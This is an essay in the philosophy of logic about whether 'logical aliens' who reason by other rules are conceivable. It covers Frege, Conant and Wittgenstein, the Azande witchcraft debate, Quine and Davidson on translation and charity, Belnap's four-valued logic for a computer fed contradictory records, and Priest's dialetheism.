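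If we can examine the law of identity and judge it true, it seems that we must understand what it would be for the law to be false, for example for a coin to differ from itself. Conant argues that Frege is under pressure to say that nobody could understand this. If so, whether the law is false was never a question, and we cannot have answered it by judging the law true. Yet Frege also regards logic as a science whose truths we can judge. Physics states truths about matter in motion, and logic, in his view, states truths about everything.

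In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Wittgenstein rejects the idea that logic is a science. He holds that the propositions of logic are tautologies, which are well formed but give no information about how things are. For example, someone who knows only that it is either raining or not raining knows nothing about the weather.

Wittgenstein distinguishes such sentences from nonsense like his example "Socrates is identical". He says this is nonsense because we have not given "identical" a meaning as an adjective of this kind, not because its meaning clashes with the rest of the sentence. If we decided that it meant "dressed the same every day", the sentence would be true or false. On this view, no combination of meanings is forbidden, and a sentence is nonsense only when we have failed to give a meaning to some word in it.

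Conant applies this to the phrase "illogical thought". We can use it for muddled thinking, such as that of the man who blamed the frost for his dry tap. But someone who believes in logical aliens means something that is fully a thought and also lies outside the laws that make thought possible, and Conant thinks the believer has not said what that would be. So when we dismiss the logical alien, the believer has not yet described a possibility for us to understand and rule out.

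Other interpreters, including Hacker and Peter Geach, think Wittgenstein believed in deep truths about logic that nobody can state. One of them would be that illogical thought is impossible. On this reading, the sentences of the *Tractatus* are nonsense but still convey these truths to a careful reader. Conant objects that people ordinarily hint at one thing by saying another. A dinner guest can hint that he wants to leave by remarking that it is late, because his remark has a meaning. A nonsensical sentence has no meaning from which a reader could work out a hint. An interpreter who explains what the supposedly unsayable truth is has also stated it.

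This objection is a good reason not to believe in unsayable truths about logic. It is weaker evidence of what Wittgenstein believed, since he could have held a view with this problem.

### Saying that there was nothing to deny

Conant acknowledges a serious difficulty in his own position. If "illogical thought is possible" has no meaning, then "illogical thought is impossible" has none either, since negating nonsense produces more nonsense. Wittgenstein's guiding idea that we cannot make mistakes in logic must also be nonsense. Here, Conant says, "the snake bites its own tail". He seems to deny that illogical thought is possible in order to show that there was nothing to deny.

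He answers that the *Tractatus* does not end in a doctrine. Wittgenstein compares his sentences to a ladder that the reader climbs and then throws away. A reader who follows them to the end no longer finds the idea of illogical thought attractive, and learns only that he is prone to an illusion. Wittgenstein calls this kind of work elucidation, a term he takes from Frege.

People do sometimes abandon a question instead of answering it. A child who asks what lies north of the North Pole may stop asking once she has looked at a globe. But she has also learned an ordinary truth about the word "north", and she could state it. "North" means towards the pole, so it picks out no direction for someone standing there.

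Conant could state his result in a similar way, by saying that nobody has yet explained "illogical thought" so that it means what Erdmann needs it to mean. This claim neither asserts nor denies anything about illogical thought, so it avoids the difficulty. It is also weaker than what many readers take from him, because it covers only the attempts so far. Conant is often this cautious himself, saying that sense has not "yet" been made of the question.

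### Stroud and the largest prime

Barry Stroud, one of Conant's critics in the 2020 volume, doubted both Conant's reading of Frege and the idea that we can explain necessary truths. According to Spinelli, Stroud also thinks the argument proves too much. Spinelli's example is the proof that there is no largest prime number. If we could not think an impossible supposition, its denial would be empty too, and the proof would establish nothing.

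One difference between the two cases might help Conant. Supposing that there is a largest prime leaves logic alone, so we can use logic to show where the supposition leads. If we suppose instead that the law of non-contradiction fails, we can no longer assume that a contradiction counts against the supposition. This explains why we could not refute a logical alien as we refute the largest prime, but it does not show that the words "logical alien" are meaningless, which is the further step that worried Stroud. *Are There Grounds of Logical Necessity?* (2023) starts from Stroud's doubts and concludes more plainly that logical aliens are either straightforward and unproblematic or something we cannot recognise as logical. Like Conant, it rejects the search for the grounds of logical necessity as misguided.

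In his reply to Stroud, Conant says that Frege's treatment of the imagined beings goes deeper than his claim that the axioms of logic are true. In 1991 Conant had blamed Frege's troubles mainly on the idea that logic is a science, but he now puts more weight on Frege's separation of thoughts from judgements. For Frege, Ann does two things when she judges that the soup is hot. She grasps the thought that it is hot, and she recognises that this thought is true. Conant prefers a view he finds in Kant and Wittgenstein, on which judging is a single act. On this view, wondering whether the soup is hot is a different act, which only someone who can judge can do. If thoughts do not exist before we judge them, we should not expect to find a thought about logical aliens that we can consider and then reject.

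Spinelli objects that one ability can depend on another and still be real. Even if we could not wonder about anything without being able to judge, it would not follow that we cannot wonder about impossible things, such as Husserl's round squares. Spinelli also mentions Basic Law V, an axiom whose absurdity is less obvious. Frege must have understood it well enough to believe it, and Russell well enough to refute it. This is a strong reply. Spinelli also finds only one argument in Conant for Conant's own view of judgement, which is that Frege's view does not fit with Kant's wider project.

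### Moore, Sullivan and Travis

Two of the other critics dispute Conant's history. A. W. Moore thinks that Descartes's remarks about necessary truths being only contingently necessary were lapses from his considered view, and Moore has since complained that Conant's reply misinterprets him. If Moore is right, Conant loses his clearest early believer in logically alien thought, but his argument against Erdmann is unaffected. Peter Sullivan (2020), in *Varieties of Alien Thought*, questions Conant's account of how Frege understood the necessity of logic. Spinelli summarises him as arguing that Frege was more of a Kantian than people usually think. Sullivan's objection matters more to Conant, who presents Wittgenstein as rescuing a Kantian insight from Frege's confusion, because the insight may not have needed the *Tractatus* if Frege was less confused.

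Charles Travis rejects the rescue itself. His essay *Where Words Fail* concerns a puzzle in Frege that Conant used as a model for elucidation. Frege distinguishes objects, which we name, from concepts, which we express with predicates such as "is a horse". To talk about this concept, we have to use a phrase like "the concept *horse*", which works as a name and so must stand for an object. Frege accepts the odd result that the concept *horse* is not a concept, and asks his reader to take his wording with a pinch of salt. Conant thinks that Frege is knowingly using nonsense to cure someone else of it, and that Wittgenstein learned a great deal from the example.

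Travis thinks that the young Wittgenstein was wrong to be impressed by this puzzle and wrong to reject Frege's idea of logic as a science. He traces both errors to the same source and prefers Wittgenstein's later work. He opens the essay with a remark from *On Certainty* that we may treat the same proposition at one time as something to test and at another as a rule for testing. This gives a less dramatic account of why we do not ask whether a law of logic is false. A shopkeeper who checks her scales with a one-kilogram weight takes the weight to be accurate, although she could check it against another on a different day. The comparison does not settle whether the laws of logic could ever be tested too.

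*Logic's Rule (Staying in the Zone)* (Travis 2023) develops Frege's thought that logic must take care of itself, so that nothing specific to one subject could ground a logical law. This is enough to answer Erdmann, because facts about human minds belong to one subject, psychology, and so cannot be what makes a law of logic hold for every subject. Someone who accepts this can say with Husserl that logical aliens would be wrong, without having to say that the idea of them is meaningless.

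### Three kinds of logical alien

Wannberg reports in *Penser comme un Autre* that the replies led Conant to reassess his original position and distinguish three uses of "logical alien". The term can refer to a real philosopher whose idea of logic is remote from ours, perhaps because it is tied to theology. Conant thinks we can understand such people because we share enough with them to identify and assess the differences. It can also refer to beings that philosophers invent, such as a deceiving God or Wittgenstein's wood sellers. These beings were designed to share no standard with us, so Conant thinks we can draw no conclusions about how they think. Finally, it can refer to a philosopher who reflects on these inventions and becomes a stranger to her own thinking, because she mistakes thought that lacks something for thought in its basic form.

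This improves on the 1991 essay because it distinguishes ordinary intellectual distance from the invented cases. But the distinction between real philosophers and invented beings depends on how much the parties share, which can vary by degree. Frege's beings might deny the law of identity when they talk about coins but keep it when they talk about sheep. An interpreter could then learn a good deal about them from what they say about sheep.

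Wannberg also complains that neither Conant nor his critics test their ideas on real cases of people who are hard to understand, such as radical changes in science, clashes between cultures and the speech of psychiatric patients. Some patients with delusions seem to reason from mad premises, while other patients speak in a way that seems to make no sense. Wannberg doubts that their doctors and families can tell by logic alone whether the gap in understanding is permanent. Frege called his beings mad without saying which kind of patient they resembled. The first kind may reason by our laws from beliefs we find incredible, in which case they would not be logical aliens. We cannot tell that the second kind, who might seem closer to what Frege had in mind, contradict us if we cannot tell what they are saying.

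## People who seem to reason by other rules

In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein describes people who sell wood in a way that seems to defy reason. They might have the unknown kind of madness that Frege spoke of, and Wittgenstein complains that Frege never said what it would be like. In a real case, an anthropologist reported that the Azande of Central Africa saw the point of a simple argument and still refused to accept its conclusion.

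### Selling wood by the ground it covers

Wittgenstein imagines people who stack logs in piles of any height and charge for the area each pile covers. Suppose they charge 5 coins per square metre. Twelve cubic metres of wood, stacked three metres high, cover four square metres and cost 20 coins. If the seller restacks the same logs one metre high, they cover twelve square metres and cost 60. Eighteen cubic metres stacked six metres high cover only three square metres and cost 15. The sellers justify these prices by saying that, of course, anyone who buys more wood must pay more.

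Wittgenstein imagines people who price wood by the area a pile covers, whatever its height. He imagines trying to correct them by taking a small pile and spreading out the logs. This might convince them, but they might also say that it is now a lot of wood and costs more. He thinks we would then presumably say that they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have a quite different system of payment.

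These people reason by ordinary logic, though their pricing policy is odd. If by "more wood" they mean wood that covers more ground, what they say about the piles is true. They also multiply as we do, and our own carpet shops charge by area.

If the wood sellers mean what we mean by "more", they are wrong about the piles, and this mistake leads to others. Barry Stroud traced its consequences in a 1965 article, "Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity". The sellers would have to believe that a plank grows when someone turns it from its edge onto its flat side. They would also have to believe that a man could pick up as much wood as he can possibly lift, drop it, and find that he had just lifted more than he can possibly lift. They might also think that they shrink when they stand on one leg.

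"Price" and "sell" cause similar trouble. A customer could buy the tall pile for 20 coins, spread it out and sell it back for 60. If customers did this, the sellers would soon run out of coins. If no one ever thought of it, or if the sellers lost their coins this way every week and did not mind, it would be unclear that the coins were money, since handing them over might be a ceremony. The story is easy to follow at first because we assume that "more", "price" and "sell" have their usual connections with weight, building and profit, and without those connections we no longer know what the people are doing.

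Riegelnik, in *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, presents Stroud's reading that Wittgenstein uses the wood sellers to steer between two mistaken views. The first is Frege's Platonism, on which the truths of arithmetic hold whatever anyone does, and the wood sellers must be insane. The second is conventionalism, on which we have adopted our ways of counting and inferring, and other people could adopt different ones. Michael Dummett had attributed an extreme conventionalism to Wittgenstein, on which nothing forces anyone adding two to say "1,002" after "1,000". Philie, in *Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity*, objects that each speaker could then mean something different by the same words from one day to the next, and it would be a miracle if people understood each other.

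On Stroud's reading, we calculate as we do because human beings respond to training in similar ways. This is a contingent fact, so people might have calculated differently. But we cannot say what a different way would have been, because each example stops making sense to us when we try to work out its details. Philie similarly holds that we can understand the idea of people who do not share our "form of life", the practices and reactions that training relies on, but that we cannot understand adding two to two and not getting four.

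It is unclear what Stroud thinks is possible if nobody can describe it. He could point to a more modest possibility. Some pupils never learn to count, however patiently someone teaches them, and perhaps all humans might have been like that. Our arithmetic would then depend on human nature, but there would be no rival arithmetic.

Philie goes further, saying that what is necessary in arithmetic is relative to a form of life. *The New Wittgenstein* (Crary and Read, 2000) collects essays that oppose this kind of reading, including one by Cerbone on the wood sellers. Crary argues in the introduction that such readings rely on the external view of language that their proponents claim to reject. Only someone who could stand outside every form of life could see that our ways of thinking have no other support. Erdmann faced the same difficulty when he compared two ways of thinking while saying that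 nobody could step outside their own.

### A clan of witches

The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande in the late 1920s and published *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* in 1937. He reported that they believed witches have a substance in their bodies, which sons inherit from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. Since members of a Zande clan are related through the male line, it seems that if one man is a witch, every man in his clan must be one. But Evans-Pritchard wrote that "Azande see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions." In practice, they regarded only a known witch's close relatives on his father's side as witches.

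*Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (French, 2011) sets out the argument in five steps taken from *Zande Logic and Western Logic* (Jennings, 1989).

1. All witches, and only witches, have witchcraft substance.
2. The children of a witch who are of the same sex always inherit it.
3. A clan is a group of people related to one another through the male line.
4. A certain man in the clan is a witch.
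5. So every man in the clan is a witch.

The argument is a textbook example of a valid inference that people reject, but it is not valid as it stands. If a man is a witch, his sons must be too, but his father need not be unless the substance can only be inherited. Without that premise, we cannot reason from the witch up to an ancestor he shares with his cousins and then down to them. The Azande probably believed something like it, since Evans-Pritchard says that they saw the sense of the argument.

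### Why the Azande did not draw the conclusion

It is hard to explain this by saying that the Azande reasoned badly in general. Evans-Pritchard found that most of their talk was common sense and that he could easily use their ideas about witchcraft as they did. They also checked for contradictions when something depended on it, so they were not indifferent to the law of non-contradiction. To find out whether a man was a witch, they gave poison to a chicken and asked it to die if he was guilty. They then repeated the test with another chicken, this time asking it to survive if he was guilty. If both chickens died or both survived, the two verdicts contradicted each other, and the Azande disregarded them.

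A second explanation is that the Azande did not accept all the premises. The philosopher Merrilee Salmon defended this view, as did Triplett in *Azande logic versus western logic?* (1988). When Evans-Pritchard pressed them, some Azande answered that witchcraft substance can be "cool" and do nothing, and others said that only very close relatives inherit it. Evans-Pritchard also reports that the relatives of a proven witch might say that he was a bastard, and so not a member of their clan. This excuse uses the inference the Azande were supposed to lack: if he belonged to our clan, we would be witches, but we are not witches, so he does not belong to it.

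Jennings replies that these were the answers of individuals, not part of established Zande thought, and that Evans-Pritchard doesn't say anyone revised their beliefs. An excuse someone gives under questioning may not be something they already believed. But Jennings's argument requires the Azande to have followed one logic as a society while each of them reasoned by another, which French finds implausible. Triplett continued the dispute in *Is There Anthropological Evidence that Logic Is Culturally Relative?*, denying that Evans-Pritchard's evidence supports the view that logical knowledge depends on what a culture endorses.

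Evans-Pritchard's own explanation was that the Azande had "no theoretical interest in the subject." They wanted to know who was making a particular child ill, and they could answer that without working out who else in the clan was a witch. *Witchcraft and selfcraft* (2009) finds a similar indifference to contradiction in a modern interaction that resembles psychotherapy, and gives the same reason, that the people involved are trying to solve practical problems.

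The Zande system of revenge is a good example. Suppose a man dies and his family uses magic to kill the witch responsible. The witch's family will also blame his death on witchcraft and avenge it on somebody else. The same death is both a just punishment and a murder. Each family kept its victim's name secret, so most people never learned that a death had been explained in both ways. The princes did, because they heard about every death. When Evans-Pritchard asked Prince Gangura about this, Gangura smiled and admitted that all was not well with the present-day system. Part of the problem was recent, because British rule had forbidden compensation and execution, the alternatives to magic. We would expect Gangura's answer from somebody who shares our logic and has inherited an awkward institution.

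The last explanation is that the Azande had another logic. Barry Barnes and David Bloor regard logic as a collection of local conventions, and Jennings agrees that Zande logic differs from ours. He says that being told it is both raining and not raining is a problem because "we cannot both take and not take the umbrella." But this assumes the law of non-contradiction, since there would be no practical problem if someone could both take the umbrella and not take it.

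David Cooper suggested that the Azande used a three-valued logic, with "true", "false" and "indeterminate", and treated the claim about inheritance as indeterminate because they could not test it. The conclusion that the whole clan are witches would then not follow. But someone who merely suspends judgement about inheritance doesn't have to accept that conclusion under classical logic either, so the third value seems unnecessary.

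Salmon showed that Cooper's logic also conflicts with what the Azande believed. In that logic, a statement of the form "S and not S" is indeterminate if S is indeterminate, and false otherwise. So if the Azande treated "all Azande are witches and not all Azande are witches" as indeterminate, they must also have treated "not all Azande are witches" as indeterminate. But they thought this was plainly true, because they had found no witchcraft substance in some of the corpses they had opened.

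French, Newton da Costa and Otávio Bueno considered a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. This logic fits the Azande, who did not draw arbitrary conclusions from their beliefs about witches, but it also fits Europeans who hold inconsistent beliefs. French points out that Niels Bohr knew his model of the atom was inconsistent and worked with it while hoping for a better one. If the same logic fits both Bohr and the Azande, its fit with the Azande is not evidence of a difference between cultures.

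In his 2011 paper, French instead proposes that the Azande regarded their beliefs about witchcraft as only partly true and partly understood, much as most people regard their beliefs about electricity. They admitted they didn't know how witchcraft killed people, and suggested asking an older man. The vagueness of these beliefs made contradictions easier to tolerate, but in everyday matters they avoided contradictions as we do.

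Peter Winch, a British philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, held that standards of logic arise from ways of living and make sense only within them. He is often grouped with those who say the Azande have another logic, but in his well-known 1964 essay he says that the European misunderstands the Azande by pressing their thought towards a contradiction where it would not naturally go. He argues that they were not trying to build a theory, so they cannot be faulted for lacking a consistent one. This is closer to Evans-Pritchard's explanation than to the idea that the Azande follow a contrary rule of inference. *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006) notes that Winch took his examples from Evans-Pritchard, and questions the spiritual attitudes that Winch attributed to the Azande.

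Lack of interest, together with a readiness to give up a premise when pressed, seems to explain the reports best. To show that the Azande had another logic, we would need evidence that, for example, they agreed that all witches' sons are witches and that a certain man is a witch's son, but taught their children to conclude that he is not a witch. Evans-Pritchard reports nothing like this.

### Bad translation

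In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argues that, in the simplest cases, no report could be evidence that people reason by other rules. He was arguing against the idea, associated with the French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl, that some peoples have a "prelogical" mentality and accept contradictions.

Quine imagines a linguist who has no dictionary or interpreter and can only observe which sentences people accept and reject. She looks for a word that turns any sentence they accept into one they reject, and vice versa, and translates it as "not". She translates another word as "and" because it joins two sentences into one that people accept only when they accept both parts. Suppose she decides that *bu* means "not" and *ka* means "and", but then hears people accept a sentence of the form "P *ka bu* P". If both translations are right, they accept "P" and "*bu* P", and since anyone who accepts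 "*bu* P" rejects "P", they both accept and reject "P". At least one word has failed the test she used to translate it, so she should correct her translation. Quine thinks that beyond a certain point, bad translation is more likely than silliness in the speaker. He later made the related charge that logicians who deny classical laws change the subject.

Better translation sometimes explains a strange statement. In 1894, a traveller reported that the Bororo of Brazil insisted, "We are red macaws." According to French, a later anthropologist found that only men say this, that women keep macaws as pets, and that the men depend on these women in important ways. He took the remark to be an ironic metaphor. But the metaphor relies on a literal belief that men and macaws are in touch with spirits, so an interpreter can read people as consistent even when some of their beliefs remain unfamiliar.

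Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, applies the idea to beliefs in general. Suppose you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the rear mast is in a different position.) He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more plausible that he uses the word differently.

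Davidson points out that a speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. An interpreter who starts out knowing neither what he means nor what he believes cannot work out one without assuming something about the other, so she has to begin by assuming that he is right about most things, by her own standards. Davidson calls this principle of charity "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory." The principle still allows for what he calls explicable error. Someone who calls a ketch a yawl in thick fog, for example, has probably just made a mistake.

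A policy that never allowed an interpreter to report inconsistent beliefs would have misrepresented the Azande. French therefore favours a proposal by the philosopher David Henderson, in which the interpreter first uses charity to translate everyday talk about chickens, fathers and rain. She can then attribute inconsistent beliefs to people if she can explain how they came to have them. Evans-Pritchard's account of the revenge system fits this proposal well, because he explains how secrecy kept the two halves of the contradiction apart.

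### What an interpreter could never find

Even if some people accepted obvious contradictions, Quine's linguist could not discover them, because she would revise her dictionary whenever it made them seem to accept one. So his argument seems to show only that we could not recognise such people, and it leaves open whether they could exist. Kant's argument that we must represent every thinker as sharing our logic had the same gap.

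In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel considers people whose mental age never passes nine. They could not understand much of our science, and a philosopher among them might conclude that there was nothing more to understand. Nagel suggests that we may be in the same position relative to other beings.

Davidson thinks the claim that we can translate any language needs an argument, because it is not obvious, and he doesn't want to make it true simply by definition. His argument starts from the fact that someone who believes in a way of thinking entirely different from ours must hold that its sentences are largely true, although we cannot translate them. To ask what "true" means here, Davidson turns to the logician Alfred Tarski, who proposed that an account of truth for a language must include, for every sentence in it, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow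 is white." The second half of this statement translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

Davidson also imagines that we could translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them.

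Tarski's test is a way to judge whether an account of truth for a language is adequate. It doesn't obviously follow that a sentence can be true only if we could translate it. The nine-year-olds in Nagel's example cannot translate a physics textbook, but many of its sentences are true. So I think Davidson has not ruled out beings whose thoughts we could not understand.

But these beings need not be logical aliens. The physics textbook obeys the law of non-contradiction, even though the nine-year-olds cannot read it. To say that other beings have a contrary logic is to say that they deny something we accept, and we could not discover this without translating at least their word for "not". If their language were wholly untranslatable, we would have no evidence that they contradict us.

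Davidson also argues that if we cannot make sense of saying that schemes of concepts differ, we cannot make sense of saying that they are the same either. He therefore does not conclude that all speakers share one scheme, though people sometimes suppose he does, so his argument gives little support to the claim that every possible mind must have our logic.

### How much bad reasoning charity allows

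The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), objects that people can reason badly in many ways while we still understand them. Psychologists have found many examples. In the 1960s, Peter Wason showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether a rule was true. Suppose the visible sides are A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right. Many choose the A and the 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break the rule.

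Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett distinguish five strengths of the principle of charity. Under the strictest, an interpreter must never translate people as contradicting themselves. They reject this version, partly because of the Azande, and say that we have no more reason to expect other peoples to share our attitude to formal logic than our attitude to science.

Davidson can reply that his principle already allows for such mistakes. The people in Wason's experiment understand what a card is, know that A is a vowel, and follow the instructions. If someone turns over the 7 and finds an A, most of them agree that the card breaks the rule. We can identify their mistake because we understand so much else of what they say and do. Davidson says the method is meant to "make meaningful disagreement possible", and that would include disagreement about logic.

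In later essays he also distinguished believing two statements that contradict each other from believing the single statement that both are true. People can do the first if they keep the two beliefs apart, but he denied that anyone can do the second. The Azande are a good example of the first. Evans-Pritchard wrote that the contradictions in their beliefs about oracles became glaring only when an ethnographer wrote them down side by side.

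This answers Stich on ordinary mistakes, but he also objects that the limits of charity may reflect our own habits. We find it easy to describe people's beliefs when they reason roughly as we do, and harder the more they differ from us. A creature might reason too differently for us to credit it with beliefs, yet still have states that guided its actions much as beliefs guide ours. We would learn little about the creature by saying that these states were not beliefs "in our sense".

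Davidson could answer that we have no idea what these states would be like if we could not say what any of them was about. That reply is fair when we can interpret nothing a creature does, but weaker when we can interpret most of it. Suppose a people talk sensibly about rain, boats and money, but insist that one sacred box is both empty and not empty. They say they are using "empty" and "not" in their usual senses, and they punish anyone who puts a hand inside. An interpreter should first look for a metaphor, a second sense of "empty", or a belief that nobody fully understands. But if she found none of these, and could explain how the doctrine arose and why it never interfered with anything they did, Henderson's version of charity would allow her to accept that they mean what they say.

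## A computer and a philosopher who use other logics

Suppose the people with the sacred box really believe that it is both empty and not empty. In standard modern logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including that the moon is made of cheese, a rule logicians call explosion. The people with the box don't draw such conclusions, and some logicians think they are right not to. These logicians have worked out other rules for computers to follow, and a few follow other rules themselves. Whether any of them are logical aliens depends on which logic is ours.

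### From one contradiction to everything

The proof of explosion takes four lines.

1. The box is empty.
2. The box is not empty.
3. Either the box is empty or the moon is made of cheese.
4. The moon is made of cheese.

The first two lines are the contradiction. The third follows from the first, because an "or" statement is true if at least one of its parts is true. The fourth follows from the second and third by disjunctive syllogism, the rule that from "P or Q" and "not P" we may infer Q. People use this rule all the time. Someone who knows her keys are in her coat or on her desk, and finds they are not in her coat, looks on the desk. The proof would work with any other statement in place of the one about the moon.

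The American logician J. Michael Dunn used to justify the last line to his students by saying that one of P and Q is true, and P is not the true one. Once a student shouted that P was the true one, as Dunn would see if he looked again at his assumption. Dunn tells the story in a paper first published in Omori and Wansing's *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic* (2019), and he says that the student was right. "Not P" normally rules out P, which leaves only Q. But this proof also assumes P, so "not P" no longer rules it out.

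A classical logician can reply that explosion does no harm. As Harman pointed out, logic doesn't tell us what to believe. Someone who discovers that her beliefs about the box imply that the moon is made of cheese can give up one of those beliefs. This is good advice if she can tell which belief is wrong.

### A hospital computer

In "How a Computer Should Think" (1977), the American logician Nuel Belnap considered a machine that answers questions by drawing conclusions from whatever its sources have entered, where the sources may disagree. According to *Multiple-valued Logics*, a perfect classical reasoner in this position would break down and start inferring every statement it could think of.

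Suppose a hospital's computer receives records from two clinics. One clinic recorded that Ann is allergic to penicillin, and the other recorded that she is not. Both recorded that she has no pacemaker, and neither recorded anything about measles. A computer that used classical logic could derive from the contradictory allergy records that Ann has a pacemaker, by the same four-line proof as in the cheese example.

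Belnap gives each statement one of four values, depending on what the sources have entered.

| Value of P | What the sources have entered | Value of "not P" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| told true | P, but not its denial | told false | Ann is a patient |
| told false | the denial of P, but not P | told true | Ann has a pacemaker |
| both | P and its denial | both | Ann is allergic to penicillin |
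| neither | nothing about P | neither | Ann has had measles |

The computer uses two rules to find the value of "P or Q". The sources count as affirming "P or Q" if they affirm at least one of its parts, and as denying it only if they deny both parts. These rules produce the table below, with the value of P on the left and the value of Q along the top.

| P or Q | told true | told false | both | neither |
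|---|---|---|---|---|
| told true | told true | told true | told true | told true |
| told false | told true | told false | both | neither |
| both | told true | both | both | told true |
| neither | told true | neither | told true | neither |

The surprising entry is "both" with "neither", which gives "told true". The sources affirm the first part, so they count as affirming the whole. They would count as denying the whole only if they denied both parts, and they have entered nothing about the second.

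Let P be "Ann is allergic to penicillin" and Q be "Ann has a pacemaker". P has the value "both" and Q has the value "told false", so by the table "P or Q" has the value "both", as does "not P". The sources therefore count as both affirming and denying each premise of the disjunctive syllogism, but no source has affirmed that Ann has a pacemaker. In Belnap's logic, an inference is valid only if the sources always count as affirming the conclusion when they count as affirming the premises. Disjunctive syllogism fails this test, so the fourth line of the proof of explosion does not follow.

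### What the computer has been told

"Both" records what two clinics have entered. It does not mean that Ann is and is not allergic, so it does not show that the computer is a mind that believes contradictions. Similarly, a newspaper editor does not contradict herself by writing that one witness saw a red car and another denies that it was red. *Revisiting the Dunn-Belnap logic* (2022) points out that even "told true" and "told false" differ from the ordinary true and false.

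The computer's designers also reason about it classically. They assume that either some clinic has entered that Ann is allergic or none has, and not both. The four values are the four possible pairs of answers to two yes-or-no questions, whether any source has affirmed P and whether any has denied it. Rodrigues and Russo (1998) translated Belnap's logic into standard classical logic and proved that the translation preserves which conclusions follow from which premises.

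The number of truth values a machine needs depends on what its designers want to record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* considers a server that collects reports from several of Belnap's computers. If one computer reports "told true" and another reports "both", the server loses information by storing only "both". It needs 16 values to keep track of every combination, and a further computer that collected reports from such servers would need 65,536. The same inferences remain valid at every level. Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, adds to Belnap's scheme a fifth value for what cannot be known. Using five or 65,536 values to record information doesn't require anyone to think that there are that many ways for Ann to be allergic.

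A person can also tolerate contradictions without using Belnap's logic. In *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis recalls that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Although these beliefs were inconsistent, he did not believe everything, and he says he did not believe all three together. His beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which he used on different occasions, and he could reason classically within each one.

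A hospital could treat its records the same way, by keeping the two clinics' files apart and never drawing a conclusion from a mixture of them. The computer would then never derive the conclusion about the pacemaker. It would also never have to report that anyone had affirmed "Ann is allergic and Ann is not allergic", which Belnap's rules count as affirmed although neither clinic entered it. But the hospital could not combine Ann's blood type from one file with her age from the other. Belnap's method may well be better for a database. Still, if ordinary logic and careful filing can achieve many of the same results, the computer's tolerance for contradictions is not evidence of an alien logic.

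### A sentence about itself

The philosopher Graham Priest holds that some statements are both true and false, regardless of what anyone has entered into a computer about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998), he and Richard Routley named this view dialetheism in 1981. Priest's best-known example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true."

If the liar sentence is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it describes, so it is true. By excluded middle, which Priest accepts, the sentence is either true or not true. Either way it is both, and Priest thinks we should accept this result.

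Some philosophers try to avoid the contradiction by saying that the liar sentence is neither true nor false. But if it is neither, then it is not true, which is what it states. Tarski proposed that no language should contain its own word for "true", so that we could call an English sentence true only in some richer language. This blocks the argument, but English seems to contain such a word already, and people need it to say things like "Most of what Ann told you today is true." Because each response has a problem, Priest's argument is serious, although accepting a true contradiction is a problem too.

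Kant faced a similar choice. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he gives one argument that the world has a beginning in time and another that it has none. He concludes that both arguments wrongly treat the whole world as an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading of Hegel on which both arguments are sound and the world itself is contradictory. Someone who starts from the law of non-contradiction will look for a mistake in the arguments, as Kant did, but Priest can ask why we should be so sure that there is one.

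Lewis admits that he has no answer to this. He writes that "no truth does have, and no truth could have, a true negation," but concedes that he cannot defend the claim against people who have called so much into question. In *logically speaking*, an interview with 3:16, Priest complains that most of Aristotle's arguments for the law are beside the point, because they attack the view that all contradictions are true or that someone could believe them all. Priest thinks that only a few are true, so he accepts the minimal principle of contradiction, that not every statement is both true and false. He must also reject explosion, which would otherwise commit him to believing everything.

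Lewis's position is more reasonable than he makes it sound. If we know anything without argument, the law of non-contradiction is a good candidate. But Kant's argument works only if the law is a condition of thinking as well as true, and Priest seems to be thinking when he denies that it holds without exception.

Priest does not exactly reject the law, either, since he accepts every statement of the form "it is not the case that both P and not P", including the one about the liar. But he also accepts that the liar sentence is both true and not true. He concludes that his own theory is both true and false.

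This makes it hard to see how Priest could ever disagree with anyone. If a waiter says that the soup is hot and Priest answers "It is not hot," the waiter can say that perhaps it is both. Priest responds by distinguishing between rejecting a statement and accepting its negation. He accepts the negation of the liar sentence without rejecting the sentence itself. But he rejects the statement that the soup is hot, and he holds that nobody can accept and reject the same statement at once. So he still treats some things as excluding others, although the word "not" no longer guarantees exclusion.

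### Changing the subject

Quine thought that people like Priest are no longer talking about negation. He says that a deviant logician who tries to deny a classical law "only changes the subject." Hjortland (2019), in *Disagreement about logic*, quotes this passage together with Quine's example of someone who has swapped the laws of "and" and "or". She accepts "it is raining and it is windy" as soon as she sees rain, but "it is raining or it is windy" only when she sees rain and feels wind. We would say that she uses "and" to mean "or", not that she has discovered a new law of logic.

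The example is convincing because swapping two words in our dictionary solves the whole problem. Nothing so simple works for Priest, because he uses "not" as other English speakers do when he talks about everyday things like trains or the weather, and differs from them only over a few strange cases.

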